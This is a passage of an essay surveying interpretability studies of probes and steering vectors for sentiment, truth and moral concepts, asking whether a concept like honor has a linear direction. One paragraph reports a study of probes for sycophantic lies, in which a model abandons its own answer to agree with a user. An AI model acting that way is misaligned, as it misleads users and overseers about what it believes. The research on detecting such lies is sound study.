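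These vectors respond to more than emotional words. A message from a user who reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feeling great has a higher projection on the "terrified" vector than one reporting 1,000 milligrams, but only in the later layers. A direction can therefore depend on what the model infers from a fact, as a direction for honor would have to.

Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat-assistant training. The main axis again correlated with valence (0.72) and accounted for 26.7 percent of the variation among the emotions. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was less stable, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Valence was already present, with a correlation of 0.48, in the vectors that the model assigns to words before any context, so part of the success of sentiment directions may come from vocabulary.

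Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, compared projections with human ratings of 44,728 English words and found a similar contrast, with a correlation of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Arousal may have scored lower because it is hard to judge from a single word how intense a situation is. Yet steering along the arousal axis changed how often the models refused requests, which the researchers attribute tentatively, and only in part, to words like "sorry" and "can't" having their own positions on these axes. If steering with a supposed honor direction made a character apologize, the steering might have changed arousal rather than honor.

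*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also found that valence and arousal organize emotion features from sparse autoencoders. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found some curvature in how models arrange emotions, but a linear description was still a good approximation.

The most important qualification comes from Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. The descriptions used four tones, including formal and casual, and addressed four kinds of reader, including specialists and children. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, subtracting the bad version's activations from the good version's gave nearly the same average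 direction for new events, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But removing this direction from the individual differences typically left 83 to 91 percent of their length.

Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Some of what it cancels is presumably just wording, but some varied systematically with tone and reader. Steering Llama along the tone part changed the tone of its sentences while preserving whether the outcome was positive or negative in 98.7 percent of cases. So the sentiment direction is real and reliable, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference between a good and a bad version of the same event. A single direction is unlikely to capture more of honor, which depends on far more than tone and reader.

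### What honor and face have in common with sentiment

Sentiment has two clear poles, and changing one word is often enough to move a text from one to the other. Honor has poles in *honored* and *dishonored*, but some people, such as the Andalusian shameless, have no honor to lose. It is unclear where they would fall along a difference in mean activations between descriptions of honored and dishonored people. Face has a similar problem, because the same person can be low in *lian* and high in *mianzi*.

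Training data contains many examples of sentiment. The word "honor" is also common, but many of its uses have little to do with anyone's standing, as when a bank honors a check. People also often discuss standing without using the word. If frequency in the training data helps produce linear directions, a model is much more likely to have one for sentiment than for honor, and least likely to have one for local concepts in languages with less text online.

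Readers mostly agree about sentiment. Choi and Weber report that even with 27 finer emotions to choose from, several raters agreed on a single label for about 83 percent of a set of Reddit comments. Honor differs most from sentiment in this respect. Paolo's friends may disagree about his silence, and a label from an outsider may reflect only the outsider's own rules. A researcher could instead ask, for example, what a Carolina gentleman of 1838 would have said. Informed readers might agree on that more often, but she would have to find such readers.

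Sentiment also helps a model predict the next word. After "I hated it. This movie is", a negative word is much more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same point about emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Honor and face can help with prediction too. In a novel about duelists, whether Paolo's friends still greet him depends on his standing, so a model that tracks it will predict the text better. However, a change in his standing may not affect the text until chapters later. The emotion vectors in that study mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and the model retrieved a person's emotion when the text mentioned that person again. Nobody knows whether a model handles a lasting reputation in the same way.

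Of the 171 emotions, *proud* and *guilty* are probably the closest to honor. Steering toward *guilty* would make the words "shame", "guilt" and "conscience" more likely. But pride and guilt are feelings, and a person can be dishonored without feeling anything.

The four versions of Paolo's quarrel, in which he fights or stays silent against an equal or an inferior, might make a good test set for honor, whereas changing an adjective won't produce one. No weighted sum of act and rank could sort them, because the two versions in which he keeps his honor contain one fight, one silence, one equal and one inferior, and so do the two in which he loses it. If a layer represents only the act and the rank, each as its own direction, the two groups have the same average and the difference in means is zero. A reliable difference would show that the model had combined the two facts, which counting positive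 and negative words could not do. The model might still represent only that Paolo had done what was expected of him, so the researcher would also need stories in which he breaks a rule unrelated to honor.

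## How probes and steering vectors can mislead

The four versions of Paolo's quarrel are too few to test a probe, because a probe could sort them perfectly by accident. A weighted sum of act and rank cannot sort them, but an activation vector holds thousands of other numbers. Suppose that one of these records whether the story mentions rain, and that only the last story does. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the probe gives these scores:

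| Story | Fights | Inferior opponent | Rain | Score | Paolo's honor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights an equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| Ignores an inferior | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| Ignores an equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| Fights an inferior | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lost |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies all four stories correctly. But if the last story is set on a dry day instead, its score rises to 2 and the probe wrongly classifies Paolo's honor as kept.

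### Why training accuracy shows nothing

With enough dimensions, the same thing happens for any set of labels. Take n examples whose activation vectors have d entries each, and suppose that none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, which requires n to be no larger than d. Write the vectors as the rows of a matrix **H** and the labels, each +1 or −1, as a list **y**. Because the rows are independent, the equations

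**Hw** = **y**

have a solution **w** for every possible **y**. A probe with these weights labels every training example correctly, even if somebody chose the labels by tossing a coin. A threshold allows one more example, which is why three numbers were enough for four stories. A thousand different stories in a 4,096-dimensional space will almost always meet the condition.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives a likely example of how a probe can mislead. For each of 36 behaviors, Braun collected 500 positive and 500 negative activation vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat. For one behavior that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference between their means. Linear discriminant analysis, another way to fit a linear classifier, still found a direction that separated them completely. But Braun fitted the direction and measured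 the separation on the same 1,000 vectors, so we can learn little from the result about how the model represents the behavior.

The usual remedy is to test a probe on examples held out from training. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell correct equations from incorrect ones. With 700 training equations and 4,096 dimensions, a probe could fit the training data perfectly. Yet on held-out equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, one probe scored only 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the probability that a random correct equation gets a higher value than a random incorrect one.

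A held-out test is useful only if its examples differ from the training examples in more than wording. If paraphrases of the same scene appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by recognizing the scene. It is safer to hold out all paraphrases of a scene together, or all the scenes from one society.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, called the control task. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well on new sentences only by memorizing the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. To check a probe for honor, a researcher could give each scene a random verdict and keep it through every retelling. If the probe scored 88 percent on the real verdicts and 84 percent on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 4 points,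 and most of its success could come from recognizing scenes. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes despite their limits.

### Contrasts that differ in more than the concept

Testing with random labels or held-out examples does not help when something else varies with the concept throughout the dataset. According to *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), a direction can reflect differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. Similarly, if a contrast relies on the word "morally", the direction may represent the word rather than the concept.

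Suppose a researcher compares passages about honored men, mostly from nineteenth-century novels, with ordinary modern passages. Suppose also that four features move the activations, each along a direction perpendicular to the others. Each feature's contribution is the difference in its frequency between the two sets of passages, multiplied by its effect on the activations.

| Feature | Honor passages | Comparison passages | Effect | Contribution |
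|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 80% | 10% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Male main character | 95% | 45% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Archaic style | 90% | 0% | 2 | 1.8 |

The difference in means has length √(1 + 1.96 + 1 + 3.24) ≈ 2.68, so its cosine similarity with the true honor direction is 1/2.68, or 0.37. Honor accounts for 14 percent of its squared length and archaic style for 45 percent. A passage from an old novel about a tavern brawl between men, with nobody's honor at stake, has a projection of (2.8 + 2 + 3.6)/2.68 ≈ 3.1. A passage about a modern woman who wins her neighbors' respect by keeping a difficult promise has a projection of 0.37. The direction would still do well on held-out passages from the same two collections, but steering with it might only make a story more violent and old-fashioned.

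Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues measured how topic imbalance in the training data affects steering vectors for ten concepts (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026). They built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single topic. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all the concepts from the average for one concept. With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

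They needed the topic labels to remove that component directly. Their own method, which doesn't need them, keeps the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It reached 0.543 on the skewed set.

Deciding what to remove is harder for honor. Masculinity is partly a confound, but the Andalusian townspeople expected different conduct from men and women, so removing everything related to sex could remove part of the concept. Removing violence could do the same for honor under a dueling code. A better test would change a character's sex and check whether the projection onto the honor direction changes as the townspeople's judgment would.

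Comparing honored men with dishonored men from the same novels would remove most of the difference in style, but the two groups would differ in valence. *AutoLexSteer* suggests a more careful contrast, in which a model guesses a word from a list of clues. For guilt and shame, both lists contain "wrongdoing", "regret" and "remorse", but only the guilt list has "confess" and only the shame list has "blush". Wang and colleagues discard pairs if a list gives the word away or the two lists differ much in length, which usually leaves about 130 of 500 pairs. One could contrast *lian* with *mianzi* in the same way.

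However, one of their filters drops contrasts that a linear probe cannot separate. This makes sense for building vectors that work, but we can infer little about how many concepts are linear from the success of the remaining contrasts.

A steering vector can also capture the format of the answer, as Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered that every statement follows, even "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob". A steering vector built from the model's successes and failures raised its accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 100 percent. But when they applied the same vector to inferences the model had already judged correctly, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the vector had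 mostly pushed the model toward answering "contradiction".

Similarly, if every honor question asks "Was he dishonored?", the direction may represent the answer "yes" rather than dishonor. Phrasing half of them as "Did he keep his honor?" would help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter design that balances labels so that nothing about an answer alone predicts the right label. The four quarrels already have this property for act and rank, but not for rain.

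### How well truth probes generalize

Nobody has tested an honor probe this way, but there is a good deal of evidence about truth probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark's explanation that such probes may identify "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

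Poulis and colleagues found one of these features in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and it classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But from layers 4 to 10, it misclassified nearly all sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while a direction that stays the same explained about 10 percent. The direction that stays the same became dominant in the middle layers, and the probe then classified both kinds of sentence accurately. If the researchers had tested only one layer, they could have concluded that the model has a truth direction or that it has none, depending on which layer they chose.

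Changing the prompt also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one in many layers. Probes also did worse on tasks that required counting. A probe that worked when the model had to check two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82. Judging a duel also requires combining several facts, so a probe that works on one-line insults might fail on a whole quarrel.

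*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes for different tasks mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, and that only well-aligned probes transferred. But probes seem to generalize better in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes generalized to negated statements on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, but on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Some of the early failures may have come from weak models.

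Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer the best defense of linear probes. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, facts about fiction and statements about ethical conduct. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but mostly failed, with scores of around 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though training on one kind had not found it.

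They also explain why cosine similarity can be a poor guide to transfer. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, and a direction with no variation cannot affect how a probe sorts examples. So they weight each direction by the variation in the test data. With **Σ** as the covariance matrix of that data, the weighted cosine of probes **a** and **b** is

**a**ᵀ**Σb** / √(**a**ᵀ**Σa** × **b**ᵀ**Σb**)

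For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates vary independently, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98. Both probes sort examples almost entirely by their position on the first axis, so they nearly always agree. In the experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained only 56 percent.

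If a probe trained on Carolina duels failed on Andalusian quarrels, the two might still share a direction. A researcher could look for it by training a probe on both societies together. Success would show that one direction can sort those two sets of verdicts. To find out whether it represents honor more generally, she would have to test it on a third society left out of the training data. Ying and colleagues recommend diverse training data for lie detectors and warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

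### Information that a model does not use

Even a probe that generalizes well may read information that the model does not use. Suppose an activation vector contains two numbers, one for whether the neighbors still greet a man and one for whether the text mentions swords. The later layers use only the first number, but the two always match in the training stories, so a difference in means gives them equal weight, (0.71, 0.71). Steering along this direction changes the story only because it changes the first number, and changing the second alone would have no effect. A researcher who sees the story change might still conclude that the model uses both.

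The truth probes show a similar gap between classification and steering. Ying and colleagues separated a general truth direction from directions specific to one kind of truth, then steered Llama 3.1 8B along each on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type, on a logarithmic scale. The specific directions increased this preference by 0.05 on average. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, although that direction separated true statements from false ones well.

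This shows that the best direction for detecting a concept may be a bad one for steering. It does not prove that the model never uses the general direction. The test contained only factual questions, which suit the specific directions, and Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. The effects were also small.

### When steering fails and when one vector is enough

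Steering can also fail, even when the contrast is clean. Braun tested steering on multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The vectors worked on average, but they made the model less likely to give the intended answer in 29 to 43 percent of test cases, depending on how Braun had worded the training prompts. For individual behaviors, the rate ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

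Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviors would be hard to steer. The first is how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction. A steering vector **s** is the average of these differences, so differences that point in opposing directions cancel out. If they all have the same length L, then

L / |**s**| = 1 / (average cosine between the differences and **s**)

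The ratio was around 2 for the behaviors easiest to steer, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. For the hardest, it was above 4, which corresponds to an average cosine below 0.25.

The second measurement is how clearly the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. Braun divided the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are 4 apart barely overlap if each has a standard deviation of 1, but they overlap heavily if the standard deviation is 4. Both measurements correlated with the size and reliability of the steering effect. These correlations come from one older model and do not prove that poor agreement causes steering to fail.

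Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behavior with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet all seven worked about equally well on average. This makes it hard to call any one vector *the* direction for a behavior. Braun concludes that some behaviors are not well approximated by a single direction.

Cosine similarity between steering vectors also does not always reliably predict whether steering will change behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors built from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had no effect on behavior.

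Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, disagree with Braun's diagnosis. They think a useful single vector often exists but takes many trials to find, because the best layer and steering strength differ between concepts. Most studies use the same few settings for every concept, so steering can appear to fail only because the layer is wrong. They searched for the best settings for 20 concepts in three models. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences agreed best cut the number of trials by about 40 percent, from 13.7 to 8.2, and hardly changed the quality of the best result. This narrower search did noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model.

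Their measure of success was reaching 95 percent of the best result found in each search, and for some concepts even the best result was poor. To help explain this, they introduced a measure called granularity:

granularity = average cosine within the same question / average cosine over all pairs

If prompts agree with a cosine of 0.8 both within each question and overall, granularity is 1, and one vector suits every question. If the overall cosine is 0.2 instead, granularity is 4, because the direction changes from one question to the next. In Gemma 3 27B, the best results tended to be worse for concepts with higher granularity (a moderate rank correlation of −0.46). In Llama 3.3 70B, such concepts tended to need longer searches (also a moderate correlation, 0.37).

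It would be useful to measure the granularity of honor across social settings instead of questions. Prompts about Carolina duels might all give similar directions, and so might prompts about Chinese banquets, while the directions for the two settings differ. If those two directions were perpendicular and equally long, their average would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so steering with it might work moderately well in both settings. If they were equally long but opposite, their average would be zero. Robertson and colleagues found that better prompts and averaging helped little with high-granularity concepts, and they suggest using several vectors and choosing among them by context.

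### Perpendicular directions as weak evidence

Researchers sometimes treat the angles between directions as evidence of how a model organizes concepts. Park and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper on categories that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", as their theory predicts for a category and its members. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern also appears where it should not.

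They ran the original code on new sets of words. Joy came out perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random, unrelated objects gave the same result as animals. When they replaced the model's word vectors with random numbers, the animal categories still gave that result, so it did not depend on training.

Part of the explanation is the way Park and colleagues measure angles. They first rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes the vectors apart. If there are no more words than dimensions, the vectors can become exactly perpendicular, and the predicted pattern then holds for any categories at all. Suppose that six letters have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that we invent a category, "blegg", for *a*, *b* and *c*. Its direction is **a** + **b** + **c**, and its dot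 product with the difference between two members is

(**a** + **b** + **c**) · (**a** − **b**) = 1 − 1 = 0

Real models have more words than dimensions, so the result is only approximate. But random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model in the original study.

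The criticism means that a low cosine needs a baseline. If a direction for honor were perpendicular to valence, that alone would not show that honor is irreducibly thick. Directions for randomly labeled stories might be just as perpendicular to valence, and the honor and valence directions might even be closely aligned by the weighted measure. The criticism does not undermine the other evidence for linear directions, such as Park and colleagues' comparison of word pairs with random pairs.

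## Moral directions found in language models and what they respond to

Researchers have extracted directions for several broad moral concepts, such as fairness, loyalty and authority. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) was an early attempt that used sentence vectors based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Fitz built a "fairness" dimension by adding up five contrasts, including "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful" and "it was joyous" minus "it was sad". Sentences about fair and unfair acts were largely separated along this dimension. But a sentence about winning a raffle would probably also score high, because some of the contrasts mostly measure how pleasant an outcome is. Three larger studies from 2026 have better controls.

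### Moral Foundations Theory

Two of the three take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory also predicts that these concerns fall into two sets, the "individualizing" ones that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and the "binding" ones that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

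Answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey about which considerations matter in judging right and wrong, often show these groups. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports that among 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. The foundations relate to one another differently in other societies. Some psychologists also think that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm.

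The binding foundations are the closest to honor. The Bedouin *'ard* depends partly on loyalty, the modesty of the Awlad Ali on deference to authority, and the Greek *timi* on chastity, which would fall under sanctity in the theory. But psychologists devised these categories to compare people everywhere, and people in Pitt-Rivers's Andalusian town didn't use them to judge their neighbors. Honor can also conflict with a foundation. A British naval officer who fought a duel after 1844 defied the Admiralty's authority, yet some of his messmates might still have thought that honor required it. Honor also depends on whether anyone heard the insult and whether the challenger was an equal, which none of the foundations covers. A good direction for loyalty would therefore represent at most one part of honor.

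### Directions from short vignettes

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu and colleagues looked for the five main foundations in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven were versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The researchers started with published one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at a student for forgetting her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more until each foundation had over 200, and human experts checked them. Another 216 vignettes described violations of social conventions only. The direction for each foundation was the average activation at the last token of its vignettes minus the same average for the social convention vignettes.

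Broken conventions are a better comparison than neutral sentences because people disapprove of both moral violations and broken conventions, but this comparison doesn't fully remove valence. On a word-based sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, the authority vignettes −0.19 and the conventions +0.01. Yu and colleagues conclude that the moral foundations don't share a single negative direction, which seems right. But the gap between loyalty and the conventions is about 0.8 times the typical spread within the two groups, so some of the loyalty direction may represent positive wording.

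They then projected Reddit posts, which human readers had labeled by foundation, onto the directions. They had not used these posts to find the directions. They measured the separation between posts about a foundation and non-moral posts as the average distance one group's projections would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within the groups. At the best layer of each base model, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, 0.24.

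These differences are small. If the projections in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 90 percent at a separation of 0.24 and by 72 percent even at 0.71. A random post about loyalty had a higher projection than a random non-moral post only about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers also picked the best layer using the same posts, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. The directions found with invented sentences also distinguish real posts on average, but too weakly to sort individual posts reliably.

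The base models already showed some separation for every foundation, so they must have learned it from ordinary text. Instruction training then strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made the Llama directions more consistent. In the 8B base model, moral posts had lower projections than non-moral ones at a third of the layers, the opposite of what the direction should produce. After instruction training, this happened at only 4 percent of layers.

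Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for four of the models to find out what the directions consist of. They selected the features most closely aligned with each direction, GPT-5.1 described the web text that activated those features most, and human experts checked the descriptions. Some features for care fit well, such as one for graphic accounts of suffering. Other features look more like topics, such as an "authority" feature that responded to job titles like "assistant professor" and a "sanctity" feature that responded to text about how the body breaks down drugs. The researchers found no feature they could confidently assign to loyalty. They attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 documents, which is plausible, but loyalty also had the weakest direction.

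### Steering answers to moral questionnaires

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added each direction to the activations while the model rated items from a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose nearly linearly as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. They used the layer with the steepest reliable response for each foundation, so this count partly reflects a search across layers. These changes to the activations lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked.

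Loyalty and authority, two of the moral foundations closest to honor, were the hardest to steer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same amount of steering changed the loyalty score about a third as much as the care score, and the authority score less than a fifth as much. Steering with a combination of ten sparse autoencoder features worked better for both.

If a direction represents a moral outlook, steering along it should also affect answers to other surveys. The researchers steered along the difference between care and authority while the models answered a questionnaire about general values. Steering toward care should make the answers place more importance on benevolence and less on tradition and conformity. The answers shifted as predicted in 76 percent of comparisons. On a question about political views, the answers shifted as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

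Andersen and Dichas had less success with steering vectors. They gave six models a Norwegian version of the questionnaire, which included two items that catch inattentive people. Three models failed this check, even though their average scores could look fairly human. Another, Qwen3 8B, passed 99 percent of the time when 1 was the lowest rating but only 30 percent when 1 was the highest, apparently because it responded to the digits rather than their meaning. A steering vector made from one pair of prompts flattened the whole moral profile instead of changing a single foundation.

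The contrast with the 14-model study is not surprising, because the two prompts in a single pair differ in many ways besides the intended one, while averaging over hundreds of vignettes cancels most of the unintended differences. A simple prompt worked much better for Andersen and Dichas. When they told the attentive models to answer as an adult Norwegian, the models' profiles moved 44 to 77 percent closer to the Norwegian average.

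Even successful steering of this kind shows only that a model rates loyalty as more or less important, which is different from understanding honor. Williams's observer, for example, can predict whom a community will condemn without changing his own ratings.

### What six moral directions have in common

If a model had a single direction for "this is about morality", separate probes for care, loyalty and authority would find roughly the same direction. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson tested this in three OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each of the six moral foundations, a linear probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones using 32 training pairs. The two sentences in each pair had a similar topic, length and structure.

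In the smallest model, each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so only held-out results count. The probes were nearly always right on the 16 held-out sentences per foundation. To check whether the directions depended on the particular training sample, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe 200 times on resampled pairs. From the seventh of the 16 layers onward, the new directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals in all but one case.

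The six moral directions had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). This suggests that the moral directions are distinct but have something in common that the non-moral ones lack.

The choice of neutral sentences could have produced this result artificially. Suppose that two kinds of sentence have average activations **p₁** and **p₂**, that a researcher subtracts the same neutral average **n** from both, and that all three vectors are perpendicular with length 1. Then

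(**p₁** − **n**) · (**p₂** − **n**) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each difference has length √2 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 1/2, even though the two concepts have nothing in common. With separate, perpendicular neutral averages, the cosine would be 0. When Reblitz-Richardson deliberately compared the non-moral concepts with one shared neutral set, their mean cosine rose to 0.53. The moral probes did not have this problem because each foundation had its own neutral sentences.

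The mean cosine of 0.26 between the moral directions suggests that they share a common vector that accounts for about 26 percent of each direction's squared length. The rest is specific to the moral foundation or is noise from the small sample. This estimate assumes that each direction is a unit vector, made up of a common vector of length a and a remainder perpendicular to both the common vector and the other remainders. The cosine between any two directions is then a².

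It isn't clear that the common part is moral, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are usually more emotional than their neutral counterparts. Sentiment was only one of the six non-moral concepts, so the comparison could not reveal a component that several emotional topics share. The right control would be a set of emotional but non-moral sentences paired with neutral ones, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having run.

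The paper also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", which is the maximum possible here. The calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, after which any one of them is determined by the other five. Six random directions also reach five, so the result is not strong evidence that the six are separate.

The directions also depended heavily on the examples used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 of the published vignettes, five per foundation. The two directions for loyalty had a cosine similarity of 0.17, and the two for authority only 0.07. Five vignettes give a very noisy average, so the true similarity is probably higher, but these results are weak support for treating either authority vector as the single direction for authority.

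### The two predicted groups

If the models organized morality as the theory predicts, the directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity would be closer to one another than to those for care, fairness and liberty. At the eighth layer of the smallest OLMo model, the average cosine is almost the same within the two groups (0.265) as between them (0.260).

Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such groupings in total, so even if the predicted one had ranked first, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so the test could not have given the theory significant support however well the data fitted it. In the smallest model, the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth, which is discouraging,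 but a weak version of the pattern could still exist.

Yu and colleagues didn't find the two groups either. They measured how well the models separated Reddit posts about one foundation from posts about another. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But sanctity, which the theory groups with them, was far from both in 12 models. Fairness, which the theory groups with care, was closer to authority than to care, also in 12. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the separation was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but 0.07 between loyalty and authority. The OLMo models differ on sanctity, which was most often grouped with care. The two studies used different measures and texts, so their results may not conflict.

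The closeness of the loyalty and authority directions would matter for honor, because loyalty and authority conflict for an officer whose friends expect him to fight and whose superiors forbid it. An honor direction built from these two would do little to distinguish fighting from refusing. However, the models may still distinguish loyalty from authority. The directions may be close because people on Reddit discuss the two in similar kinds of post, such as those about politics.

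### Dilemmas are more than their parts

Researchers can also use conflicts like the officer's to test whether a complex moral situation is the sum of simpler ones. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to separate each type of dilemma from neutral text.

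The directions for two moral foundations, such as care and authority, contribute only a little to the direction for dilemmas between them. Even at the best layer, an average of only 11.8 percent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane containing its two foundation directions, compared with 4.4 percent for planes of unrelated foundations. If the dilemma direction were a weighted sum of its two foundation directions, the figure would be 100 percent.

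The paper suggests that the remaining 88 percent represents the conflict itself. Some of it may, but a good deal probably reflects style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the sentences used for the foundations were plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that the dilemmas formed a separate cluster from the foundations, and that this separation disappeared when everything was projected onto the space of the six moral directions. Noise probably also explains a good deal of the remainder, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. Still, the result suggests that combining the directions for loyalty and sanctity is unlikely to produce a direction for honor.

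### Moral judgment or the word "morally"

Neither study fully separates morality from evaluation in general. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, requires a judgment of somebody's conduct and contains the word "morally". Part of a model could respond to any of the three.

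They wrote minimal pairs, in which a better and a worse version of a phrase differ by one to three tokens, and had five people rate them without knowing the purpose. They kept the 227 pairs for which at least four raters agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, involved some other standard, or involved no standard of conduct.

| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
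|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

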